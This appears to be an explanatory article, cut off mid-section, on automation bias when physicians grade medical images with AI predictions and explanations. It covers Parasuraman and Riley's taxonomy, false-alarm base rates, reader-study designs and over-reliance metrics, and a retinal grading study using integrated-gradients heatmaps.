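# Automation bias in clinical decision support: how a model's predictions and explanations change physicians' grading accuracy

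## Automation bias, and the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over one's own examination of the evidence. In medicine it can arise whenever a physician reads an image with a computer's answer in view. For example, a physician might be grading a photograph of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. She sees a few tiny red dots and decides on "mild", but the screen also shows a model's grade of "moderate". A patient with a mild grade can usually wait for the next routine photograph, while one with a moderate grade usually goes to a specialist. Changing her grade to match the model's corrects a mistake if the model is right, but introduces one if her original grade was right.

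The software here is a form of clinical decision support, meaning a program that uses a patient's data to advise a clinician on diagnosis or treatment. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, date the first such systems to the 1950s and note that simple ones are already built into ECG machines and the record systems that warn of drug interactions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, distinguishes decision support, which supplies an interpretation, from older instruments such as laboratory analysers, which supply a value for the clinician to interpret. The physician therefore has two readings of the same image and has to decide what to do when they differ.

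Grading means placing an image on an ordered scale. The usual scale for diabetic retinopathy has five steps, from no disease to the proliferative stage, in which fragile new vessels grow. A prediction is the model's output for one image, which may be shown as a single grade, a set of probabilities or a risk score. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, 2026) describes a mammography system that scored each examination from 1 to 10 (1 to 7 was low risk, 8 and 9 intermediate, and 10 high) and marked suspicious regions. An explanation is whatever the software adds to show why the model gave that output. Often this is a heatmap, a colour overlay marking the image regions that most influenced the output, but language models can also write a few sentences of reasons. The explanation concerns the same output from the same model, so it is not a second opinion.

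### Parasuraman and Riley's four terms

Much of the vocabulary for how physicians respond to a model's output comes from outside medicine. In their 1997 review *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automated systems into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Their examples include cockpits, factories and trains.

Use is a person's choice to engage automation or rely on it. For example, a radiologist may read a mammogram and then decide whether to switch on the computer's marks. Trust, mental workload and risk all influence the choice, but Parasuraman and Riley thought use was hard to predict because these factors interact and individuals differ so much. An unsigned 2026 summary of their paper, *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation*, describes these influences in more detail. People tend to rely on automation when they trust it more than their own skill,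 and they may keep relying on it even when it fails. The effort of deciding whether to consult an aid can deter them from using one that would have helped. Operators cite workload as a reason to automate, but laboratory experiments that made the task harder often failed to change what people did. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, also treats reliance as a comparison between the aid's reliability and one's own.

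Misuse is relying on automation when one should not. Parasuraman and Riley link it to workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how noticeable its state indicators are. According to the 2026 summary, they drew on flight-simulation experiments in which people caught over 70% of engine malfunctions when they monitored the engines by hand, but far fewer when automation did the monitoring and they had other tasks. When watching the automation was their only task, they caught nearly all of them. Complacency was greatest when the automation's reliability was constant. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation failed and the crew did not step in.

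Conti gives a hypothetical clinical example. During a busy screening session, a radiologist opens a mammogram on which the AI tool has flagged nothing, signs the report as negative without looking closely, and misses a small spiculated mass (one with spiky margins) that the tool also missed. The simulator evidence applies only loosely to this case, because a pilot watching gauges has to notice a change, while a radiologist has the whole image in front of her and is supposed to examine it anyway.

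Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. In hospitals, the familiar example is a physician who closes a drug-interaction warning about a real danger without reading it because the last thirty warnings were irrelevant. Parasuraman and Riley attribute most disuse to false alarms.

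Abuse is a failing of designers and managers rather than operators. It occurs when designers automate a function, or managers introduce the automation, without due regard for its effect on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the engineers did not find convenient to automate. According to the 2026 summary, one of the paper's cases is a transit-train collision to which management contributed through a policy of refusing manual control in bad weather. This appears to be the Washington Metro accident of January 1996, in which, according to the Federal Transit Administration, a train operator died at the end of a line.

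Holm and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital case that comes close to abuse, though they do not call it that. A junior doctor in a crowded emergency department is seeing a patient with chest pain. Following the department's guideline, she consults a newly acquired AI system, which she believes is more accurate than the average cardiologist. It gives a 76% likelihood of condition A, 13% of B and 11% of everything else combined. She treats for A, but the patient has condition E, for which that treatment is dangerous. Holm and colleagues think she was "set up" for the error by time pressure and by the instruction to have confidence in the system, and that overruling it may have felt like overruling a senior colleague on the phone. If this is abuse, the fault lies in introducing the system without asking how a junior doctor with very little time would treat a figure like 76%, not in buying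 an accurate system.

Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse (too much reliance) and disuse (too little). The two effects have different causes, which can occur in the same product. If a manager cuts the time for each image because the AI has already graded it, physicians lose the time they would have used to check the output, and they accept more of it unchecked. If a designer sets the alarm threshold low because she fears missed disease above all, the physicians who have to deal with the resulting false alarms stop paying attention to them.

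### How a good detector comes to raise mostly false alarms

Parasuraman and Riley's point about false alarms concerns base rates. Designers often choose a threshold by trading false alarms against misses and leave out how rare the condition is among the people the system will examine. The arithmetic takes a minute. Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity, so that it flags 90% of diseased cases, and 90% specificity, so that it correctly leaves 90% of healthy cases alone. Run it on 1,000 images in a population where 1% have the disease. Ten cases have the disease and the detector flags 9 of them. The other 990 are healthy, and it flags 10% of those, which is 99. That makes 108 alarms, of which 9 are true, or about 8%. In general:

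share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The same detector looks very different in a clinic where one patient in five has the disease.

| Per 1,000 cases | 1% prevalence | 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased cases | 10 | 200 |
| True alarms | 9 | 180 |
| False alarms | 99 | 80 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 8% | 69% |
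| Diseased cases with no alarm | 1 | 20 |

Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* explains that a positive result means more for a patient with a distinctive rash and a fever than for someone picked at random, because the disease is common among people with those symptoms. A detector that worked well in a specialist clinic can therefore produce too many false alarms in general screening, even if the software hasn't changed.

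Sensitivity and specificity of 90% are realistic. Sánchez reports a trial of an autonomous retinopathy system in 900 people with diabetes that reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. At 1% prevalence, those values would give about 101 alarms per 1,000 people, about 9 of them true. Retinopathy is much more common than that among people with diabetes, so the trial was closer to the right-hand column. At 1% prevalence and 90% sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 99.1% for half of all alarms to be true. A designer can usually achieve some of that increase with a stricter threshold, but the system would then miss more disease.

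A physician who carefully checks the 108 flagged images will find no disease in eleven of every twelve. The chance that a given run of twelve alarms contains no true one is a little better than one in three. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observed that operators often respond slowly or not at all to such warnings, even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold strict, because the dangerous condition is usually so rare. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* reports an experiment in which 138 undergraduates worked at a demanding manual task while alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75% of the time went off. The title refers to a habit of answering alarms about as often as they are true. A physician who did that at 1% prevalence, choosing blindly, would follow up 9 of the 108 alarms and on average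 find fewer than one of the nine diseased patients. This is a worst case, since physicians can glance at the image before deciding, but it shows that ignoring most alarms can feel justified and still lose nearly all of the detector's benefit.

The detector raises no alarm on 892 images, and only one of those patients has the disease, so the absence of an alarm is correct 99.9% of the time. Over months, a physician could learn to dismiss the alarms, which is disuse, and to trust the detector when it raises none, which invites misuse.

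### Commission errors, omission errors and anchoring

The term automation bias comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who in 1996 described people using a computer's output "as a heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. The idea grew out of cockpit research. In a simulation that Mosier and colleagues reported in 1992, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, 75% of the pilots followed it, compared with 25% who made the same error with a traditional checklist. These figures come from one simulated emergency, and a pilot facing an engine fire has less time to reconsider than a physician grading a retinal photograph.

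Mosier and her colleagues divided the resulting mistakes into commission and omission errors. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when the physician correctly graded the retina "mild" and then changed the grade to a wrong "moderate". An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it, as in Conti's mammogram. Some definitions of commission error are stricter than others. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026), which tested AI agents rather than physicians, counted a commission error only if the agent had answered correctly before it saw the false finding. A looser definition, which counts every wrong answer that matches wrong advice, overstates the effect of the advice because it includes errors the physician would have made unaided.

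Alberdi (2009) argues that omission errors with computerised alerting tools often come from complex decision-making under uncertainty rather than laziness, and that they depend on the particular case, the operator's skill and the design of the computer. The figures above lend this some support. Where the absence of a flag is correct 99.9% of the time, it is evidence of health, and a physician who uses it to decide a doubtful case is reasoning from that evidence, even if she sometimes misses disease as a result. If Alberdi is right, telling physicians to be more careful would leave much of the problem in place.

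Anchoring, which people often confuse with automation bias, means staying too close to the first judgment or suggestion one meets, whatever its source. Conti illustrates it with a radiologist who notices subtle spiculations around a lesion, sees that the AI tool has given it a low malignancy score, drops her concern and reports the lesion as likely benign. The biopsy finds an invasive carcinoma. That case could equally be called automation bias, since her own suspicion seems to have come first and the machine's score displaced it. The order of events separates the two. If the model's grade appears before the physician has formed a view, a final answer close to that grade may reflect anchoring, automation bias or both. If she commits to "mild" first, anchoring keeps her close to her own answer, and she may stick to it when the model is right.

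### What Goddard and colleagues found in health care

*Automation bias*, by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), is the standard review of the older evidence. They searched several research fields, focusing on health care, for evidence of how often automation bias occurs, how severe it is, what makes it stronger or weaker and what might reduce it, and included 74 papers. They noted that most studies find that decision support improves performance overall, but thought that researchers often failed to recognise the new errors it can introduce. They concluded that the bias "appears to be a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields" (quoted in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*).

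Holm and colleagues, who take their definition from this review, list high workload, complex tasks, time pressure, and trust and confidence in the system as causes. They call the bias quite common in medical decision-making, both in experiments and in actual practice, and say that countermeasures can reduce it but cannot reliably remove it. According to the account of Goddard's review in PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, people rely less on technology as they gain experience and confidence in their own decisions, but familiarity with a system can make them less alert to its faults and lead clinicians to doubt their own instincts.

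How far the review's findings apply to current systems is uncertain. The review appeared before deep learning reached medical imaging, and its studies tested conventional computer programs. It also combined studies of tasks as different as flying and prescribing. The review is good evidence that the effect exists, but its results can't reliably predict the size of the effect when a physician grades retinal images with a modern model.

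### When following the model is the right choice

Goddard and colleagues define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely, which assumes that some amount of reliance is correct. For a good model that amount can be large. If a physician alone grades 80 of 100 images correctly, the model grades 90 correctly, and their errors are independent, then the model is right in 18 images where she is wrong, and wrong in 8 where she is right. If she always takes the model's answer, she corrects 18 mistakes and makes 8 new ones, for a net gain of 10. That gain does not depend on the errors being independent, because it is the difference between 90 and 80. But all 8 new mistakes are commission errors, even by the strict definition. Anyone who counted only those would call her biased, even though always following the model serves her patients better than reading the images unaided.

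Holm and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on legal grounds. They argue that when clinicians rightly believe a system outperforms them on average, it would be "perverse" not to expect over-reliance, and that in most such cases the clinician is not negligent. They make an exception for very obviously flawed advice.

The physician can do even better than by always deferring, because she has some sense of when she is likely to be right. Suppose that on images where she feels sure, she is right 97% of the time and the model is still right 90% of the time. By the same calculation, she is right in about 78% of their disagreements on those images, so she should keep her answer. Sánchez calls the sensible pattern calibrated reliance. The clinician forms her own view first, treats the output as one piece of evidence and looks into any disagreement. In uncalibrated reliance, she anchors on the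 output and settles disagreements by deferring to it. Sánchez presents these as two ends of a scale and does not claim to have observed clinicians who fit either.

Holm and colleagues discuss an algorithm that shows how deferring to a model can be harmful. It predicted the risk of death in hospital patients with pneumonia, and it classed those with asthma as low-risk because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care, where treatment improved their survival. A physician who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous has evidence that the algorithm could not use. If she disregards that evidence because the algorithm is accurate on average, she shows automation bias, but her decision looks the same to an observer as sensible deference. Telling the two apart requires at least a record of what she would have answered without the model, and the design of a reader study determines whether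 that record is available.

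## How a reader study measures what a model changes

In the clinic, a physician usually reads each image once, so there is no record of how she would have read it without the model. A reader study creates that record by having physicians ("readers") interpret a fixed set of cases under set conditions, including at least one without the model. Researchers score every answer against a reference standard, such as a biopsy result or a specialist panel's consensus. Many studies compare the image alone with the image plus the model's prediction. Others add a third condition with an explanation, such as the heatmaps used in research on retinal grading.

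Radiologists call the usual design a multi-reader multi-case study. It uses several readers and many cases so that the result doesn't depend too heavily on one skilled reader or one unusual image. Designs differ mainly in whether the unaided answer comes from the same reader on another day, the same reader a minute earlier, or a different reader.

### The same readers come back after a break

In a fully crossed study, every reader reads every case in every condition. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for makers of software that marks suspicious regions on scans, notes that this design gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. In the cross-over version it describes, researchers randomly split the cases into halves A and B. In the first session, each reader reads A unaided and B with the model. After a washout period,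 a break meant to let her forget the images, she reads A with the model and B unaided.

Each reader is thus compared with herself, and each case with itself. Fatigue in the second session or improvement with practice affects both conditions, so it cancels out.

Memory of particular images is harder to remove. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions, but published studies have often been less strict. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) reviewed 110 published radiology experiments. Of the 68 where memory could have mattered, 15 showed at least one condition in the same order to every reader, and six left no gap between sessions. The median gap was 14 days. The evidence the review cites on forgetting is fairly reassuring. Readers recognised images slightly better than chance after minutes to days, and had no conscious memory of them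 after 50 days. *BAT-RM* (2026), a study of software that outlines treatment areas for cervical cancer radiotherapy, used a four-week gap because a pilot found no significant recall after 14 days. The pilot had only three readers and 20 cases, so it could easily have missed some recall.

*Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* reports washout periods between readings that ranged from a few hours to two months, and warns that a reader's diagnostic criteria may change during a very long one.

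Some studies give every reader the two conditions in the same order, so practice effects don't cancel out. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first unaided and then with a model two weeks later. Any benefit from practice therefore makes the model look more helpful. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* used the opposite order, with three radiologists reading 180 chest X-rays first with computer marks and then without. Readers could remember the marks during the unaided reading, which would make the two conditions look more alike. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) always put the unaided reading first to avoid this.

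Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, varied which condition came first. They had 51 high-school students with no medical training judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis with and without a model, 28 days apart. Under one of their two reference standards, accuracy was lower in the second session (an odds ratio of 0.76), whichever condition came second. In a fixed-order study, that drop would have looked like an effect of the condition that came last. The break also reduced the sample, because 17 of the 68 students who enrolled missed the second session.

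### Answer, see the advice, answer again

In a sequential study, the reader records an answer, sees the model's output, and then keeps or changes her answer, all in one sitting. She needs no washout period, because the image is still in front of her and remembering it does no harm. A major advantage is that researchers see every change of answer as it happens.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) ran a reader study in which 46 physicians each answered 16 written dermatology questions. A retrieval system built on the language model Llama-4 Scout gave them suggested answers with cited sources. With this advice, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, physicians changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

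Some of the change may not be due to the model, because the physicians also got a second look at each question, and Chanda and colleagues concede that their design cannot separate the two effects. Their counts allow a rough check. In 44 decisions the physician's first answer and the system's answer were both wrong, and by subtraction, none of the final answers in those 44 was right. If a second look alone corrected many answers, it should have corrected a few of these. These questions were probably harder, and the wrong advice may have discouraged physicians from rethinking, but the result suggests that most of the 110 corrections came from the advice.

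The FDA also warns that a reader who expects help may put less effort into her unaided answer, which would inflate the gain. It suggests withholding the model's output on a random share of cases and telling the reader only after she has answered. Baltay and colleagues checked for this problem differently, by having students in the aided session answer before the model's output appeared. Those first answers were right 60.4% of the time by the original labels, the same as in the separate unaided session, so there was no sign that the students had put in less effort.

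A physician who writes "mild" before seeing the model's prediction may also anchor on that grade. Having physicians grade first is itself one proposed remedy for over-reliance, so a sequential study may understate the influence of a prediction that is on the screen from the start. Earlier work on detection software had found that sequential and separate readings gave similar results, but *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance* found a larger difference between them with a system that supported diagnosis. It suggests that order matters less in detection because the reader adds the computer's marks to her own either way.

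Combining study designs can compound their problems. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read each chest X-ray without the software and then with it, and repeated both readings a month later using a differently tuned version. Each radiologist therefore read every case four times, and the analysis did not adjust for the repetition.

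### Different readers for each condition

The remaining option is to assign readers at random to work with or without the model. No reader sees a case twice, so memory of a case or practice on it can't affect the results. But differences between the readers in each group can hide the model's effect or be mistaken for it. Suppose physicians' unaided accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a study puts 20 of them in each group. Even if the model does nothing, the two group averages will differ by more than 3 points about one time in three. A real gain of 5 points would fail to reach statistical significance more often than not.

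In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), each reader took nine cases, three unaided, three with the model DeepSeek and three with the agent ClinGeX. Three different people read each of the 45 cases, one in each condition. Because every reader took the same number of cases in each condition, a strong reader helps all three equally. But on any single case, a difference between conditions could be due only to the different readers.

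When researchers compare aided readers with a separate unaided group, they can find that the aided group did worse when the model was wrong, but they cannot identify individual physicians who abandoned a correct answer.

### What to count

The basic measure is accuracy split by whether the advice was right or wrong, because an average can rise while performance on the wrong-advice cases collapses. If a study records first answers, it can go further:

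- over-reliance = correct first answers changed to wrong after wrong advice ÷ all correct first answers that met wrong advice
- under-reliance = wrong first answers kept despite right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

Chanda and colleagues report the complements of the under-reliance and over-reliance rates. Physicians adopted correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, so under-reliance was about 36%. When they had been right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases, so over-reliance was about 35%. Because there were only 48 such cases, the true over-reliance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 49%.

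An automation bias rate depends heavily on its denominator. Rosbach and colleagues' rate of 7% is not directly comparable with the 35%, because they divided by all aided readings, including those where the model was right. Counted the same way, the 17 answers that Chanda's physicians gave up come to 2.3% of 736 decisions. Baltay and colleagues report over-reliance of 15.6%, which counts every aided trial where the student's final answer matched a wrong prediction, even if the student had been wrong from the start. The model was wrong in 30% of trials, so students agreed with it in just over half of those.

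The washout also weakens Rosbach's figure. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells. A pathologist who estimates 27% one day could well estimate 23% two weeks later, even without a model. If 23% is on the wrong side and the model's prediction is too, the change counts as automation bias. A second unaided reading would show how often estimates cross the threshold without a model.

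Agreement is the share of a reader's final answers that match the model's. It is easy to collect because it needs no reference standard. On a two-choice task, agreement equals the reader's accuracy on cases where the model is right and the reader's error rate on cases where the model is wrong. Agreement alone therefore cannot distinguish excellent judgement from blind copying, and a figure of 85% could result from either.

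For a graded scale, researchers often use weighted kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

weighted kappa = 1 − (weighted disagreement observed) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

With the common quadratic weights, the penalty for a disagreement is the square of the distance between the two grades, so it is 1 for "mild" against "moderate" and 9 for "none" against "severe". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because kappa corrects for chance agreement, it depends on the mix of cases. For example, if two graders agree on 90 of 100 images in a yes-or-no task and each calls half the images diseased, kappa is 0.80. If they still agree on 90 but each calls only a tenth of the images diseased, the agreement expected by chance is 82%, and kappa falls to 0.44.

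Kappa can also measure how much readers agree with each other. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) used Fleiss' kappa, a version for several readers that doesn't account for how far apart their grades are, to test whether assistance made pathologists more consistent. Readers who all copy the model's output will also become more consistent, even on images the model gets wrong.

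When the answer is a number, a study can measure how far the reader moved toward the model's prediction. The weight of advice is (final − first) ÷ (advice − first). A pathologist who starts at 20%, sees a model prediction of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model based on a similar idea and found that the prediction influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate. Like agreement, this measures influence but not whether the influence helped.

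Confidence ratings help to show whether readers know when they are likely to be wrong. A rise in confidence is welcome if it comes with right answers, but worrying if confidence in wrong answers rises just as much. In Rosbach's study, experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the model less, while higher confidence during the aided readings was associated with relying on it more. Reading times also need careful interpretation, because a faster reading may be a less careful one. *BAT-RM* rightly included the software's 18 seconds of computing in the aided total. A sequential study can't measure time saved, because readers always give an unaided answer before the aided one.

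### Where assistance stops paying

Suppose physicians are right 80% of the time unaided. With the model they are right 95% of the time when it is right and 50% when it is wrong. If the model's error rate is e, then:

aided accuracy = 0.95 × (1 − e) + 0.50 × e = 0.95 − 0.45e

| Model error rate | Aided accuracy | Change from 80% | Rise in agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.5% | +10.5 points | +16.5 points |
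| 20% | 86% | +6 points | +18 points |
| 33.3% | 80% | 0 | +20 points |
| 40% | 77% | −3 points | +21 points |

Assistance stops improving physicians' average accuracy when the model is wrong in one case out of three. A correct prediction raises their accuracy by 15 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by 30, so the break-even error rate is 15 ÷ (15 + 30). A model with that error rate is much less accurate than the physicians, but it doesn't lower their average accuracy because they reject half of its mistakes. If they copied every prediction, the break-even rate would be 20%, the same as their own error rate without assistance.

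The last column shows why agreement is such a poor guide. It rises most where the model does the most damage.

The table assumes that physicians would rely equally on a model that is wrong 10% of the time and one that is wrong 40% of the time. It also assumes that their unaided accuracy is 80% both on the cases the model gets right and on the cases it gets wrong. This second assumption usually fails, since a blurred photograph or a borderline lesion is hard for physicians and models alike. Suppose physicians alone score 85% where the model is right and 60% where it is wrong, which still averages 80% at a 20% error rate. Then right advice raises their accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 10. The break-even point moves from one model error in three cases to one in two, because physicians would have made most of the mistakes on the wrong-advice cases anyway.

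Unaided accuracy can also be higher on the cases the model gets wrong than on those it gets right. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed limb X-rays to 94 student and qualified radiographers in 2021, with output from an image classifier that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Unaided, participants were right 49.2% of the time where the model was right and 62.3% where it was wrong. After they saw the model's diagnosis, their accuracy on the cases it got wrong fell by nearly 5 points, to 57.5%. Comparing that figure with their overall unaided accuracy of 52.2% would make the wrong advice seem helpful. With only 21 examinations, the higher unaided accuracy on the model's errors may well be chance, but the researchers could see it only because they had recorded unaided answers for each group of cases.

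### Enriched case sets and planted errors

Disease and mistakes by a good model are both rare in screening. Fifty images drawn at random from a population with 1% prevalence would more often than not contain no disease, so researchers enrich the set with diseased or difficult cases. The FDA accepts this but lists the ways it distorts results. The higher prevalence inflates the share of positive calls that are correct. Readers who notice the higher prevalence may also start calling more disease, which shifts sensitivity and specificity. And if the software helps most on hard cases, a set full of them exaggerates its benefit. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* lists keeping readers unaware of the prevalence as a feature of good design, though readers can still guess that it is high if they find disease in ten of the first twenty images.

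The guidance advises against choosing cases by how well the software did on them, which makes sense when the aim is to estimate its benefit to patients. A study of over-reliance, however, needs cases the model gets wrong, because over-reliance can be observed only when the advice is wrong. Baltay and colleagues chose their 50 images so that the model was wrong on 15. Average accuracy on such a set is a poor guide to accuracy in practice unless it is reweighted by the model's real error rate, as in the table above.

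Other researchers plant the errors. In the *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* experiment, the radiologists believed they were looking at AI output with 80% sensitivity and specificity, but the researchers had drawn the marks by hand to reach those figures. Planting errors lets researchers randomly choose which readers get right advice and which get wrong advice on the same image, which removes the unequal baselines. But a hand-made mistake may be more or less obvious than a real one, so Rosbach and colleagues used a working model. It was highly accurate on about half their patches and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because some images came from different datasets than its training data.

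All of these readers know they are in a study and that no patient depends on their answers. That could make them more careless, or more careful because someone is checking. What they hear beforehand probably matters too. Chanda's invitation did not mention that the advice would sometimes be wrong, whereas the radiologists in the eye-tracking study knew to expect errors. Working conditions can differ even more from those in the clinic, as over 40% of Rainey's participants took part on a mobile phone.

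### When the reference standard leans towards the model

These measurements depend on knowing which answers are correct. Suppose a model misgrades 10 of 100 images, and the panel that sets the reference standard sees the model's output while grading. If the panel accepts four of the mistakes, the model's measured accuracy rises from 90% to 94%. A physician who kept the right grade on those four images is marked wrong, and one who switched to the model's grade is marked as improved. The study would then record automation bias as a benefit, because the panel had the same bias. Hiding the model's output from the panel prevents this, as does using biopsy results in place of the panel's grades where they exist. The FDA also asks that nobody serve both on the panel and as a reader.

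Labels can favour a model even if no grader has seen its output. Baltay and colleagues took their knee X-rays from a public repository, and the model had been trained on labels from the same repository. By those labels, assistance raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. One radiologist and two trainees then regraded the images without seeing the labels, the model's output or the students' answers. They placed 23 of the 50 images in the doubtful grade between healthy and diseased. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis.

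The original gain had come mostly from the doubtful images. On those 23 images, seeing the model's output changed 116 answers from "wrong" to "right" and 26 from "right" to "wrong". The model had been trained on the repository's labels and moved students towards those labels on images that the new panel could not classify, so it is unclear whether it helped them.

Most of the change in the result came from excluding the doubtful images rather than from relabelling. On the 27 clear images, the gain was small and non-significant under the old labels as well as the new ones. Over-reliance fell from 15.6% to 11.4% when the doubtful images were excluded, and then to 7.8% under the new labels. The new panel's labels are also not clearly closer to the truth than the old ones. The panel members' independent grades agreed only slightly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.18 on the five-grade scale), although most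 were within one grade of each other, and they tended to be higher than the repository's grades.

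## Retinal grading with images only, with predictions, and with heatmaps

In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (2019), Sayres, Taly and colleagues at Google had ten ophthalmologists grade 1,796 retinal photographs from 1,612 people with diabetes. Depending on the photograph, the ophthalmologist saw it alone, with a model's prediction, or with the prediction and a heatmap.

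Over-reliance and under-reliance on earlier computer aids prompted the study, according to Medical Xpress' *Google research shows how AI can make ophthalmologists more effective* (2019). The Google researchers thought a model that could "explain" its predictions might avoid some of these problems.

### Ten ophthalmologists and 1,796 photographs

Five of the readers were general ophthalmologists, four were retina specialists and one was a retina fellow, an ophthalmologist training in that specialty. The photographs came from EyePACS, a telemedicine service for eye screening. In Ophthalmology Times' *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* (2019), Ehsan Rahimy, who co-wrote the study and consults for Google, says that 70% of the images showed no retinopathy, which is typical of people with diabetes. This made the mix much closer to ordinary screening than in most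 reader studies.

Readers used the five-step scale of none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. Choosing the exact step is hard even for experts. In *Examining the Visual Search Behaviour of Experts*, a 2025 study of 23 optometrists and ophthalmologists working without a model, 64.8% of responses matched the reference grade, and 86.3% were correct on whether to refer the patient. Moderate disease was the hardest to grade, with an exact match 37.5% of the time. Sayres and colleagues measured both exact agreement on the five steps and the sensitivity and specificity for moderate or worse disease, the usual threshold for referral.

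The reference standard came from adjudication, in which retina specialists debated every image they disagreed on until they all accepted one grade. Sayres and Krause (2018) describe the procedure in *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models*. They found it more accurate than a majority vote and better at picking up subtle signs such as microaneurysms, the tiny red dots of early disease. In their earlier work with an adjudicated test set, the model's kappa was 0.84, compared with 0.80 to 0.84 for individual ophthalmologists and 0.82 to 0.91 for retina specialists. The readers were therefore getting advice from a model that graded about as well as a good general ophthalmologist.

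Each reader saw each image only once, in one of the three conditions. If the images were split evenly, each reader graded about 600 per condition, for a total of about 6,000 readings per condition. Because no reader graded the same image both with and without assistance, the study cannot show how often readers gave up a correct grade after seeing a wrong prediction.

### A prediction with five bars

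In the prediction-only condition, which Sayres and colleagues call "grades only", readers saw a histogram showing the model's score for each of the five grades. This gives a reader more information than a single grade. For example, a model might give one image 98% for "none" and another 55% for "none" and 40% for "moderate". The top grade is the same for both, but the second image deserves a longer look.

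Sayres and Krause show two images from the study. In one, the adjudicators found proliferative disease. Two of the three doctors who graded it unaided missed the disease, while all three who saw the model's correct prediction caught it. The other image had moderate disease, but two of the three unaided doctors graded it "none". The model's histogram had its highest bar at "none" and a smaller bar at "moderate", yet all three doctors who saw it answered "moderate". Sayres and Krause suggest that the smaller bar may have prompted them to look more carefully.

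That's plausible, but two images are very little evidence. The doctors in each group of three were different people, and the researchers picked these examples from nearly 1,800. If every doctor had a one-in-three chance of grading such an image correctly, three doctors would all succeed about once in 27 images without any help.

The second image also shows a problem with measuring agreement. A researcher who compared the final grades with the grade that had the model's highest bar would count three doctors as rejecting the prediction, although all three used it if Sayres and Krause are right.

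### How integrated gradients produces the heatmap

The heatmaps came from integrated gradients, a method introduced by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It gives every pixel an attribution, a number for how much that pixel contributed to the model's score. Calculating attributions requires a baseline image for comparison, which for photographs is usually completely black.

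Imagine fading slowly from the black image to the photograph. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient for each pixel, meaning how fast the score would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. It averages these gradients over the whole fade, then multiplies the average by the pixel's total change in brightness. With F for the model's score, x for the photograph, x′ for the baseline and α running from 0 (black) to 1 (the full photograph):

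attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The average matters because the gradient at the finished photograph can be misleading. In a toy model with one pixel, the score equals the pixel's value up to 1 and then stays at 1. The pixel is 0 in the baseline and 2 in the photograph. At the photograph, a small change in the pixel doesn't change the score, so the gradient is 0 and the pixel looks irrelevant, even though it is the only reason the score rose from 0 to 1. Along the fade, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the pixel's change of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

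This is exactly the change in the score, and the match is no accident. Integrated gradients always satisfies a property called completeness:

sum of all attributions = F(photograph) − F(baseline)

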